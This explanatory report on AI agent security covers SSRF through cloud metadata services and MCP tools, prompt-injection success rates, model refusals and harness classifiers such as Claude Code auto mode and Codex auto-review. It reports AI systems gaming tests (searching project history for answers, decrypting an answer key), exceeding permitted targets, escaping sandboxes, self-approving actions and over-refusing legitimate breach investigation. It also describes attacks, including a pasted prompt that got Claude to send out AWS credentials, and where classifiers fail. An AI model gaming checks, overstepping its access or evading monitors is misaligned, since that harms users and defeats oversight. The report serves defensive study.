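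In the same figures, more than half of the new machines still accepted IMDSv1 almost a year after the console change. Many companies start machines with scripts and their own images, and the console's default does not affect those machines. When the Fedora Project, which makes another version of Linux, switched its own images, it noted that an image without the special mark starts machines with both IMDSv1 and IMDSv2 on.

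Defaults for new resources also do little to change existing ones. AWS began blocking public access to new storage buckets in April 2023, yet the share of buckets open to the public fell only from 1.5% to 1.48% between Datadog's 2023 and 2024 studies. Microsoft made a similar change in November 2023, and its share fell from 5% to 2.6% within a year.

The contrast is starker among newer AI services. Microsoft's Azure Foundry, which lets customers run AI models in its cloud, creates long-lived keys for each new resource by default, and Datadog found in 2026 that 97% of organisations using it had left this setting unchanged. On Amazon Bedrock, a similar service where customers must choose to create such keys, only 17% of organisations used them. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, since a key can exist without anyone using it, but a thief can still steal and use an unused key.

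When IMDSv2 was optional, every owner who wanted protection had to check every machine. Now that it is the default, only owners with old software have to act, and they will usually notice because something stops working. These failures sometimes affect people who never heard about the change. AWS reduced that risk by letting customers count IMDSv1 requests before turning IMDSv1 off, which also made the long delay harder to justify.

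A default that suits most customers can be wrong for someone who runs an agent. According to AWS's *Configure instance metadata options for new instances*, making IMDSv2 the default for an account also gives new machines a hop limit of 2, so that software in containers can keep getting credentials. IMDSv2 closes the route through a simple flaw in a website, but the hop limit of 2 leaves open the route from a container. An owner who puts an agent in a container to isolate it has to lower the limit to 1, or turn the metadata service off if nothing else on the machine needs it.

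## Have AI tools brought the same flaw back?

Since late 2025, researchers have found SSRF in ChatGPT, in two programs for running and managing AI models, and in many MCP servers, which offer tools to agents. *Otto Support*, from the security testing company Bishop Fox, describes SSRF in MCP servers as one of the "old web vulnerabilities in new packaging". That description fits most recorded cases, in which ordinary server code fetched an address without properly checking it and no model made a decision. A few cases are new because the model's choice of address is part of the attack.

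### What changes when an agent makes the request

In older cases of SSRF, an attacker had to find a website feature that fetches addresses and send it one. Security Horror's *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* (2026), a post on a personal security blog, points out that with an agent, the attacker only has to put text where the model will read it, such as a document or web page. The model may then call the fetching tool itself. That tool could be on a private network that the attacker has no other way to reach.

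A research agent's job also includes fetching whatever pages seem useful, and the model picks each address from the user's request, a search result or the last page it read. A check on the destination is still possible, since hardly any research task needs the machine's own credentials, but somebody has to build it. Metorial's *Fetch MCP Server*, the listing for a tool that fetches web pages for models, warns users to be careful because the tool can reach internal addresses. That leaves the check to whoever installs the tool.

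Getting stolen credentials out is harder for the attacker when the flaw is in an agent's tool. A website with an SSRF flaw may return the response straight to the outsider, but an agent's tool returns it to the model. The attacker then needs a further step, such as a second tool call, which gives the harness or an egress control another chance to stop the theft. This only helps if outsiders can't call the tool directly.

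### Flaws that needed no decision by a model

LMDeploy, a free toolkit from Shanghai AI Laboratory, runs AI models on a server, including models that can interpret pictures. A user can send the web address of a picture, and the server fetches the picture for the model. According to the developers' advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), the server fetched any address without checking whether it was internal. This exposed the metadata service and anything else the server could reach.

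The security company Sysdig set up a vulnerable copy of LMDeploy as a decoy. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that the first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared on GitHub's main advisory page in April 2026. The developers had posted the advisory on the project's own page three days earlier, so the attacker may have had longer to prepare. The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes. The first tried to get credentials from AWS's metadata service, and others looked for databases on the same machine. Because the target was a decoy, the attack is evidence of how quickly attackers act, but not of harm to LMDeploy's real users.

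The attacker switched between two models during the session. Sysdig suggests this may have been because some models refuse suspicious inputs. But a refusal could not have stopped the requests, because LMDeploy fetches the picture before the model sees it. At most, the model could have declined to describe what came back.

LMDeploy's developers put the fix in the server's code, as a check that rejects internal addresses. IMDSv2 would have protected the credentials even without the fix, because the picture loader could not send the PUT request needed to get a token. Sysdig considers requiring IMDSv2 the most worthwhile single control against flaws of this kind, partly because machines that run such models often have broad roles, with access to training data and model files. IMDSv2 would not have kept the attacker away from the databases, which Sysdig recommends should always require a login.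 Sysdig also recommends egress control, which should be fairly easy on a server that only needs to contact its model storage and logging service. But it would apply that control in the cloud network, where it could not block requests to databases on the same machine.

MLflow, a platform for developing models and agents, can send automatic notices to a web address that a user registers, and it has a feature for testing that address. According to MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), the public record of the flaw, MLflow checked only the original address. It then followed redirects without checking where they led, and looked up the site's name again without making sure it still pointed to the same machine. Anyone who could reach the server could use the test feature without logging in and read the reply from an internal service.

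MLflow's developers fixed the check in version 3.15.0. MITRE published the record on 17 August 2026, and two days later the US cyber security agency, CISA, added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026) also reports this. CISA's listing is stronger evidence of real attacks than Sysdig's decoy, although neither agency identifies a victim or a loss. IMDSv2 would probably have protected the credentials here too, because notices of this kind normally go out as POST requests, and MITRE does not list the request type or the headers among the things an attacker could control.

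The flaw in ChatGPT gave the attacker more control over the request. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up for a particular purpose, and its "actions" let it contact outside services at addresses the user supplies. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure* reports that Jacob Krut, a security engineer, found that OpenAI did not properly validate these addresses. Krut obtained an access token for the identity that OpenAI's machines used in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, which could have let him into the infrastructure behind ChatGPT. OpenAI rated the flaw as high severity and quickly patched it, but the published accounts don't specify whether it changed the feature, the network around it or both.

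*ChatGPT Exploited Through SSRF Flaw in Custom GPT Actions* (Underhill, 2025) explains that in this case too a person, not a model, chose the address: Krut supplied it and pressed a test button. Two protections failed. OpenAI accepted only encrypted web addresses, which should have ruled out Azure's metadata service, but its servers followed a redirect to an unencrypted address. The metadata service also required a fixed header, but the feature let users add their own headers.

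AWS had cited this second weakness as a reason for requiring a session token in IMDSv2. A token would have made Krut's task harder, but it would have protected the credentials only if the feature could not also send a PUT request to the metadata service. Neither SecurityWeek nor Underhill says whether it could.

### The Grafana server, where IMDSv2 would have failed

Grafana displays measurements and logs from a company's computer systems, and its MCP server lets agents query them. Grafana Labs' *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header* (July 2026) disclosed that an outsider could make the server send its Grafana token to a destination of the outsider's choice. Grafana Labs described this as a confused deputy flaw. Its fix stopped the server from sending the token to unintended destinations, but the server would still contact them.

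Grafana Labs' *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header (grafana_api_request)* (2026), published in August, disclosed that a caller could still direct requests to internal services, including the metadata service, and read the replies. The caller could also choose the type of request and its contents. Grafana Labs rated the flaw 9.1 out of 10 for severity.

Pillar Security had reported the second flaw, and its researcher Ariel Fogel tested it on an imitation metadata service that required a session token, as IMDSv2 does. Fogel (2026) explains in *Valid, But Never Issued* that callers controlled both the request type and the headers, so they could make the server request a token and then use it to get the test credentials. IMDSv2 alone would therefore not have protected a real machine.

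A hop limit of 1 might have done so where the MCP server ran in a container with its own virtual network. This could apply to many installations, since people have downloaded the server's container image more than 1.9 million times. A role with few permissions would have limited the damage in any case.

Fogel also found that anyone who could reach the server could call its tools without logging in. The server checked that a session identifier had the right format, but not that it had issued the identifier to that caller. Grafana Labs considered a login an improvement rather than a vulnerability fix, but added one in version 1.1.0 within hours of assessing the report. The login is optional, so an owner who changes nothing gets no protection from it, as with IMDSv2 in its early years.

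The same version fixed the SSRF flaw, which needed a separate change because a login controls who can call the tool, not where the tool can connect. A company's own agent would normally be logged in, so if a web page misled it, the login would let its request through.

### Fixing one program at a time

The developers of LMDeploy, MLflow and Grafana's MCP server all put their fixes in the program that sends the request. When that program is an agent's tool, this counts as harness filtering. The developers don't run their customers' networks, so this is the natural place for a fix, but each fix protects only one program, and only against the requests its check catches.

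The check in the MCP Registry, a public directory of MCP servers, is a small example. OSV's *CVE-2026-44430* (2026) describes how the directory's software tried to avoid private addresses but missed some less common kinds. The developers fixed this in version 1.7.7. An egress control that allowed only necessary destinations would not have depended on the developers thinking of every kind of internal address, but a directory that has to contact many publishers' sites could not have a very short allowlist.

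Blocking internal addresses also doesn't help when the attacker directs requests to an external address. Blueinfy's *SSRF in Azure MCP Server Tools* (2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft's MCP server for Azure that let an attacker with few privileges make the server send requests to a destination the attacker controlled. Grafana's July flaw was similar. IMDSv2 would not have protected the Grafana token, because the token was already in the server's settings. A server that only works with one company's systems can have an allowlist of those systems, which is much safer than a blocklist.

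### How common is SSRF in MCP servers?

The most quoted figure is 36.7%, from a study by the security company BlueRock. Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* puts the sample at more than 7,000 MCP servers, which would mean over 2,500 had the problem. Security Horror calls these servers "potentially vulnerable". An unofficial copy of BlueRock's MCP Trust Registry page omits the word "potentially", puts the sample at more than 7,500 and describes the method as "code-level evaluations".

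A code review can show that a tool accepts any address, but not whether the machine running the tool has valuable credentials, whether that machine requires IMDSv2, or whether a firewall blocks the request. The 36.7% is therefore better read as a rough estimate of the share of servers that lack an adequate check on destinations, not the share from which an attacker could steal something.

*Hunt Them All*, a larger study by Oliveira and Fiser at the security company Trend Micro, is a reason for caution about automated reviews. The researchers used an AI agent to examine the code of about 19,000 MCP servers for flaws of every type. It flagged 17,558, and a second pass left just over 15,000. Another model checked a random sample of 2,287 of these and kept 438. The researchers reviewed those 438 by hand and judged 93 to be exploitable, or about 4% of the sample. SSRF was not among the three most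 common types, so it made up less than a fifth of the 93.

The two results can't be compared directly because BlueRock's percentage is a share of servers, while the 4% is a share of suspected flaws that a model had flagged. BlueRock may also have used a more reliable method than Trend Micro's first pass. But if most of what an automated review flags can turn out to be harmless, a figure without a published manual check deserves some doubt.

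However, Oliveira and Fiser's standard for counting a flaw may have been too strict for agents. They discounted some flaws in servers that run on a user's own computer, because an attacker with direct access to such a server would already have a more serious way in. But an attacker can also gain indirect access, by placing a prompt injection in text that the user's agent reads. The researchers acknowledge that some of these flaws could still be exploitable, for example by an attacker who redirects an agent's requests to a malicious model.

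### When the model chooses the address

A model that refused every suspicious fetch would not have prevented the attack on LMDeploy or closed the flaws in MLflow, ChatGPT and Grafana's MCP server, because in each case an outsider could send the address directly to the software. These cases provide useful evidence about checks in code and about the metadata service, but almost no evidence about how reliably models refuse.

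MarkItDown, a Microsoft tool that converts files and web pages into text for models, is closer to a case where refusal could matter. Its MCP server accepts any web address. BlueRock's researchers used it to get credentials from AWS's metadata service on a machine that accepted IMDSv1. Petri notes that IMDSv2 offers better protection. IMDSv2 should have stopped this theft, because the tool only fetches the address it receives.

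Microsoft told the news site Dark Reading that the flaw did not create significant risk, because a user would have to deliberately use the tool in a way Microsoft had not intended. The tool's documentation, reproduced in Glama's *MarkItDown-MCP*, partly supports this. It says the server is meant for local use with trusted agents, and by default the server accepts connections only from the machine it runs on.

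Microsoft's answer is reasonable for a person who deliberately types in an internal address, since that person may already have access to the machine. It is much weaker for an agent, because a trusted agent can read an untrusted web page that misleads the model. The harmful request would then come from the same machine as the legitimate ones, even though the user had done nothing unusual. But the researchers chose the address in BlueRock's demonstration, so the demonstration is evidence of what the tool would do if a model called it with that address, not of how often a model would do so.

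OffSeq's *CVE-2025-5276* describes a flaw in mcp-markdownify-server, a different conversion tool, and explicitly includes the model in the attack. An attacker writes a prompt, the agent's software reads it, and the agent calls tools that fetch addresses the attacker chose. The model could stop the attack by declining to make the call. A destination check in the tool could also stop it if the address were internal, even if the model had been misled. The entry describes a possible attack and does not report a real one or how often models complied.

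Vulnerability databases probably miss many cases of this kind because they list defects in particular products. If a model follows a planted link using a fetching tool that works exactly as its documentation warns, there may be no defect to list and no new version to install. People are more likely to learn about these cases from investigations of incidents such as the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents used SSRF themselves.

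## How far can a model's own refusals be relied on?

Several recent models resist more than 95% of the prompt injections in their developers' tests, but an attacker who fails can often try again. Refusals are much less reliable when the harmful instruction comes from someone the model has reason to obey. Models also refuse some legitimate work, including the investigation of a real breach. The main advantage of refusals over a fixed rule is that a model can consider an action's purpose.

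### How developers teach a model to refuse

Developers usually train a model to refuse after it has learned to write text and code. One method is to collect examples of good responses to risky requests and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make similar responses more likely. In another, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a grader scores each attempt. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so if the grader rewards declining harmful actions, the model declines them more often.

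Anthropic creates ambiguous situations in training and rewards Claude for pausing instead of assuming what the user wants. It also shapes the training with a written constitution, which favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions. Written principles can apply to situations that no training example covered, though nobody can be sure in advance how a model will extend them.

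A company that builds a product on the model can add its own rules in a system prompt, the general instructions that the harness puts before the user's request. This takes minutes and doesn't change the model's weights. But the rules are only text in the prompt, so they make a forbidden action less likely but not impossible.

None of these methods reliably removes an ability. Anthropic points out that models are probabilistic, so defences in the model affect what an agent tends to do, but not what it could do. A model that can help an administrator work out how a credential leaked could use much the same knowledge to steal one. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable, which anyone can use, has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.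 A model also normally picks among likely tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal in one run and a tool call in the next.

Developers also want a model to stop at limits that nobody wrote down, even when no attacker is present. Anthropic has seen Claude search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and work out which benchmark it was taking so it could decrypt the answer key. In Anthropic's experience, more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal.

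Training can change this tendency quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, based partly on the Hugging Face incident, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a similar improvement at Anthropic in controlled tests.

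The fall from 48% to zero is impressive, but OpenAI wrote the test after the incident, so it measures a kind of failure the company already knew about. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate tests for related behaviour, such as whether the model respects warnings and whether it leaves a decoy target alone while working on a difficult hacking problem. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

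### Failure rates in published tests

Prompt injection is easier to measure, because a tester can define the action an attacker wants and count how often the model takes it. Anthropic reports that about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security testing company. The success rate was 5–6% when the attacker could adapt and try 100 times.

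How often a model fails depends heavily on how the attack reaches it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks sent directly through chat, and more often on those that came through tools or outside content. OpenAI's own automated attacker, GPT-Red, generated the direct attacks.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Sol, which was released in October. The model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one in 10,000 direct attacks and one in 35 indirect attacks succeeded. The indirect figure matters more for an agent that reads web pages and email. Cross cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which showed that an indirect injection could take data without the user doing anything.

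How well a model resists attacks also depends on the kind of work it is doing, so a result from one setting may not hold in another. VentureBeat compared two results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

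A result of zero successful attacks also doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. If attempts are independent, 200 failures in a row are still consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, using the usual rule of thumb of three divided by the number of attempts. At that rate, an attacker who can make thousands of attempts could expect dozens of successes.

Newer models generally resist attacks better. Digital Applied (2026), in a summary of the Claude Fable 5 system card, reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against that model, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

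But the 2.09% for Opus 4.8 is higher than the zero for Opus 4.6, an older model. A harder test is a more likely explanation than a weaker model. Developers change their tests, and Anthropic, for example, assessed Claude Sonnet 5 partly on a new benchmark. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that there was no rigorous, standard way to compare agents' resistance to prompt injection. Each company used its own methods, and nobody independently verified the results. Comparing two models on the same test is therefore much more informative than comparing Anthropic's percentages with OpenAI's.

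### What repetition does to a small failure rate

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 0.1% per attempt, the chance over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.7 was 5–6%, even though the attacker could learn from each failure, which should have raised it above 9.5%.

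The likely reason is that the attempts were not independent. Some situations may be almost impossible to exploit, while others are much easier. Suppose an attack never works in 92% of situations and works 1.25% of the time in the other 8%. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 0.1%, and after 100 attempts the attacker succeeds in about 5.7% of situations, close to what Anthropic measured. The graphical interface results for Opus 4.6 show the same pattern. At 17.8% per attempt, eight independent attempts would have been enough to exceed 78.6%, the success rate measured after 200 real attempts.

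An attacker gains little by persisting against an agent in a strong situation, but an agent in a weak situation is more vulnerable than the average indicates. An attacker who finds a text that works can use it again.

A widely used agent faces many attackers, or one attacker whose text reaches many copies of the agent. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 10,000 attacks would succeed about ten times on average, whether or not the attacks are independent. The actual number will probably be near ten if the attacks use different texts against different targets, but it could vary much more if they all use the same text against identical agents, since nearly all of them might fail or a large share might succeed.

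These rates are per attack, not per page an agent reads. If one page in a thousand contains an attack, an agent that reads 10,000 pages meets about ten attacks, and at 0.1% each it has about a 1% chance of giving in to at least one. Many real attacks are probably also cruder than those in a benchmark. A good model's refusals may therefore be enough for a single careful user for a long time. But a company that runs millions of tasks would need a failure rate of about one in a million to keep the chance of any success below 1% across 10,000 independent attacks. That is a hundred times lower than the rate for direct attacks on GPT-6 Sol.

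The harm from each failure matters as much as the number of failures. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have rejected the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. If a new model fails a tenth as often but has access that lets each failure do ten times the damage, the expected loss is the same.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI relies on refusals alone. Anthropic calls its model-level defences strong but says they can't be the only protection because they will never be 100% effective. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* puts model alignment alongside sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

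### When the user gives the harmful instruction

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested an attack that deceived the user instead of the model. The researcher emailed an employee a request that looked like ordinary collaboration, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt read like routine setup instructions, but one step asked Claude to read the employee's AWS credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. In 25 retries, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

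With only 25 runs, the true rate for this prompt could be as low as about 80%, and the result may not apply to other prompts. Even 80% is far above the 0.1% on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic says its model-level defences are based on the user's intent. That works when a planted instruction leads away from the user's task, as in the earlier web page example. In the exercise, the user had submitted every step, so there was no mismatch between the request and the action for the defences to detect.

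Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. Many would have, but an experienced contractor might well ask why a setup script needs to send credentials to an outside address. That step was suspicious no matter who requested it, and a developer could train a model to be warier of it. But administrators sometimes have good reason to move credentials between systems, and the model may be unable to tell whether the company owns the destination.

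Asking the employee about the harmful step might have worked better here than refusing. They presumably hadn't noticed it, so the question would have given them a chance to see what they had pasted. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could be relied on in such a case, either to block the outgoing request or to keep the credentials file out of Claude's reach.

Anthropic's staff then shared the prompt in Slack, the company's chat system, to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack and could pick it up. The team added a distinctive string to the discussion so that they would notice if one did.

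### What refusals do well

A model's training carries over to every product that uses it. A small company that connects a model to its files, with no sandbox and a very simple harness, still benefits from the developer's work on refusals. Anthropic accepts that the model layer has to compensate when defences in the environment aren't available.

A model can also refuse an action without a list of forbidden actions, which can have gaps like those in the MCP Registry's address check. It can decline a fetch that doesn't fit its task even if it doesn't recognize the address, although it won't do so every time.

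Refusals are most useful when the agent needs a permission that it could also misuse. Suppose a company asks an agent to clear out old files. The agent needs permission to delete files, but a permission setting can't easily distinguish a forgotten draft from the only copy of last year's accounts. The model can read the request and the files, and can usually tell them apart. A second model in the harness that reviews tool calls could make the same judgment, but only if it gets the same information.

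A model can also ask before it acts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier than Sonnet 4.6 did, for instance by asking what a requested item is for before starting work. Anthropic also found that Claude checks in with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often. Anthropic credits the model's training for this, though the figures don't isolate the effect of training. They do show that much of the extra caution on complex tasks comes from the model.

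### What refusals cost

The developer pays for the training and for the outside testers who attack the system. A company that uses the model gets the refusals without building anything, but it can't retrain a commercial model whose refusals don't suit its work. It can only adjust the system prompt, ask the developer for different access or choose another model.

For users, the bigger problem is often that a model declines useful work. On tests of cyber-related requests in Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate ones. Pausing causes a similar problem, since an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful.

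Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one model with two levels of safeguards, so comparing their scores gives a rough estimate of how much the stricter level reduces performance. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post on a personal blog, paddo (2026) points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to the cyber safeguards in a footnote, although the affected tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

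These safeguards include more than the model's own refusals. With the earlier Fable 5, according to paddo, a classifier passed the hardest tasks to the older Opus 4.8. Such a handover can weaken security, because security then depends on the fallback model's resistance to attack. paddo reports that in Anthropic's tests of attacks on the 5.1 models, every successful attack ran on the fallback model.

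Hugging Face met the same problem while investigating the July 2026 breach. Commercial models refused its investigators' requests, so they used an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run. The evidence of an attack includes the attacker's own commands, so a request to analyse it can look like a request for help with an attack. Refusals hindered the investigators but not the agents that carried out the breach, which OpenAI had been running with reduced refusals as part of an evaluation.

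The investigators could continue with the open-weight model, but attackers can also download one and retrain it to refuse less. Anthropic offers defenders a Cyber Verification Program, through which organisations can apply to use Mythos. A company would be wise to apply before it has a breach to investigate.

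## What can the harness catch, and what does it miss?

The harness has both the user's request and the proposed action, so it can block an action the user has permission to take but didn't ask for. The environment usually has no record of the request. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes this difference in the company's security work, where software on the machine reports suspicious activity and Codex's logs help explain what the user and the agent were trying to do.

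Filtering in the harness catches much that would otherwise go through, and a second model seems to catch more than a person clicking through prompts. But the model that checks actions in Claude Code's auto mode still misses about 17% of overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. It misses far more when the request is ambiguous.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule compares a command, file path or address with a pattern. It takes almost no time to run and always gives the same result for the same input. For example, a rule can let an agent run a project's tests without asking for approval.

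Many limits that developers want can't be written as permission patterns. For example, no pattern can enforce "never commit secrets", because that depends on a file's contents. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines the security instructions that developers write for Claude Code in ordinary language, and estimates that 16.6% have a matching built-in control. The true share is probably lower, because the estimate counts a match whenever a rule could block the command or path, even if the rule couldn't express the whole condition.

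Users also write rules that are too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026, that 5% allowed every shell command, and that another 43% had rules for languages such as Python. Those language rules are nearly as permissive as allowing every command, because a Python program can delete files or contact a website. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found similar Python rules among a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI. One user had given Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself with its safeguards off.

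### Permission prompts

A permission prompt leaves the decision to the user, who knows best what the request meant. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and the company's August 2026 figure is 97%. Most prompts are probably for safe commands, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, perhaps because they find a plan easier to judge than a command or think it more worth reading.

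Anthropic tested users' attention more directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, and adding the testers' rejections would have stopped only six more.

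The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the result to support making auto mode the default. But software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describe the same habit. They say they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure.

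Developers who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. A command can delete data or expose a secret without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices approved actions without close review more often than other developers, so awareness alone seems unlikely to solve the problem.

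Frequent permission prompts also lead people to turn the protection off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. A sandbox makes many prompts unnecessary, and Anthropic's sandbox cut them by 84%.

Some products don't always ask for permission when their settings imply that they will. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested the Claude chatbot with a tool set to "Needs approval". The chatbot sometimes approved actions itself, such as creating an email draft, and users could prevent this only by blocking the tool.

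### Review by a second model

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a decision by a second model. The harness lets Claude read and search files without review. It also allows edits inside the project folder, since the user can inspect those later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the second model, a classifier that decides whether they are dangerous and whether the user authorised them.

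The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and text planted in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. A separate check scans tool results for prompt injection and adds a warning before the agent reads them.

One case from Anthropic's incident log shows why a safety check should consider the user's request. A user asked Claude to "cancel my job", and Claude tried to delete the job with the most similar name. If the user's account had permission to delete that job, an access rule would have allowed the deletion. Auto mode is meant to block it because the user never identified that job, which could belong to someone else.

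When the harness blocks an action, it sends Claude the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than get around the restriction. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops and prompts the user. If no user is available, it ends the session.

### What the error rates mean

Anthropic measured false blocks by running the system on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions. The system blocked 0.4% of them, or about 40. Anthropic measured misses using 52 real overeager actions that an employee had denied or someone had flagged afterwards. The system let through 17% of these, or about nine.

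With only 52 examples, the true miss rate for actions like these could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which might be harder for a classifier to recognise too.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. A slower stage then reasons about whatever the fast stage flagged. Applied to 1,000 overeager and 100,000 benign actions, Anthropic's rates give these results:

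| Check | Overeager actions allowed | Benign actions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1,000 | 0 |
| Fast stage only | 66 | 8,500 |
| Both stages | 170 | 400 |

Adding the slower stage lets through 104 more overeager actions but avoids 8,100 false blocks. With both stages, 830 of the 1,230 blocks are correct, or about two-thirds. If overeager actions were ten times rarer, the same classifier would make 483 blocks, and only 83 would be correct.

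A false block usually leads to one retry, so 400 of them may be tolerable. The harm from the 170 misses depends on what the agent can reach. A single miss that deletes a production database could outweigh the benefit of the 830 correct blocks.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without agreeing to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

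Later tests suggest that auto mode has improved against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, and Anthropic responded by giving the classifier more information about the project. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, measured partly on examples Anthropic had not seen. Anthropic warns that these figures do not estimate the miss rate in real use.

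### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's auto-review checks fewer actions because Codex works in a sandbox. *Auto-review* explains that a second agent approves or denies only Codex's requests to cross the sandbox's boundary. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions within OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have prompted the user under manual approval. The second agent approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative after four denials and asked the user after three.

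Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of user-approved requests to leave the sandbox. A denial could be a false block or a correction of a careless approval. On synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection in three attack categories. The injection figure falls to 90.2% when the test includes deletion and data tampering, although OpenAI considers most of those misses too minor to block.

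OpenAI's 9.7% miss rate on overeager actions is not directly comparable to Anthropic's 17%, because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones. The reviewers also receive different information. OpenAI's can read tool results and occasionally look up missing facts, which helps it identify what a command will affect but also exposes it to text from outside.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products with 72 prompt injection scenarios, each tried ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with auto-review. Most of Claude's protection came from the model, since the average success rate without auto mode was only 0.09%. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access, but that setting removes the sandbox as well as the reviewer, so the test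 doesn't isolate the reviewer's contribution. OpenAI also released a new version of auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

### Ambiguous requests and unchecked actions

Auto mode does much worse when a request doesn't make its limits clear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cleaning up files or cancelling jobs. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded what the request authorised. This is consistent with Anthropic's 17%, because the researchers chose tasks where mistakes about authorisation were likely.

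Part of the problem was that many actions never reached the classifier. Edits inside the project folder made up 36.8% of the actions that changed something. When the expected command-line tool was unavailable, Claude sometimes got the same result by editing a file that recorded the system's state. Even among the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

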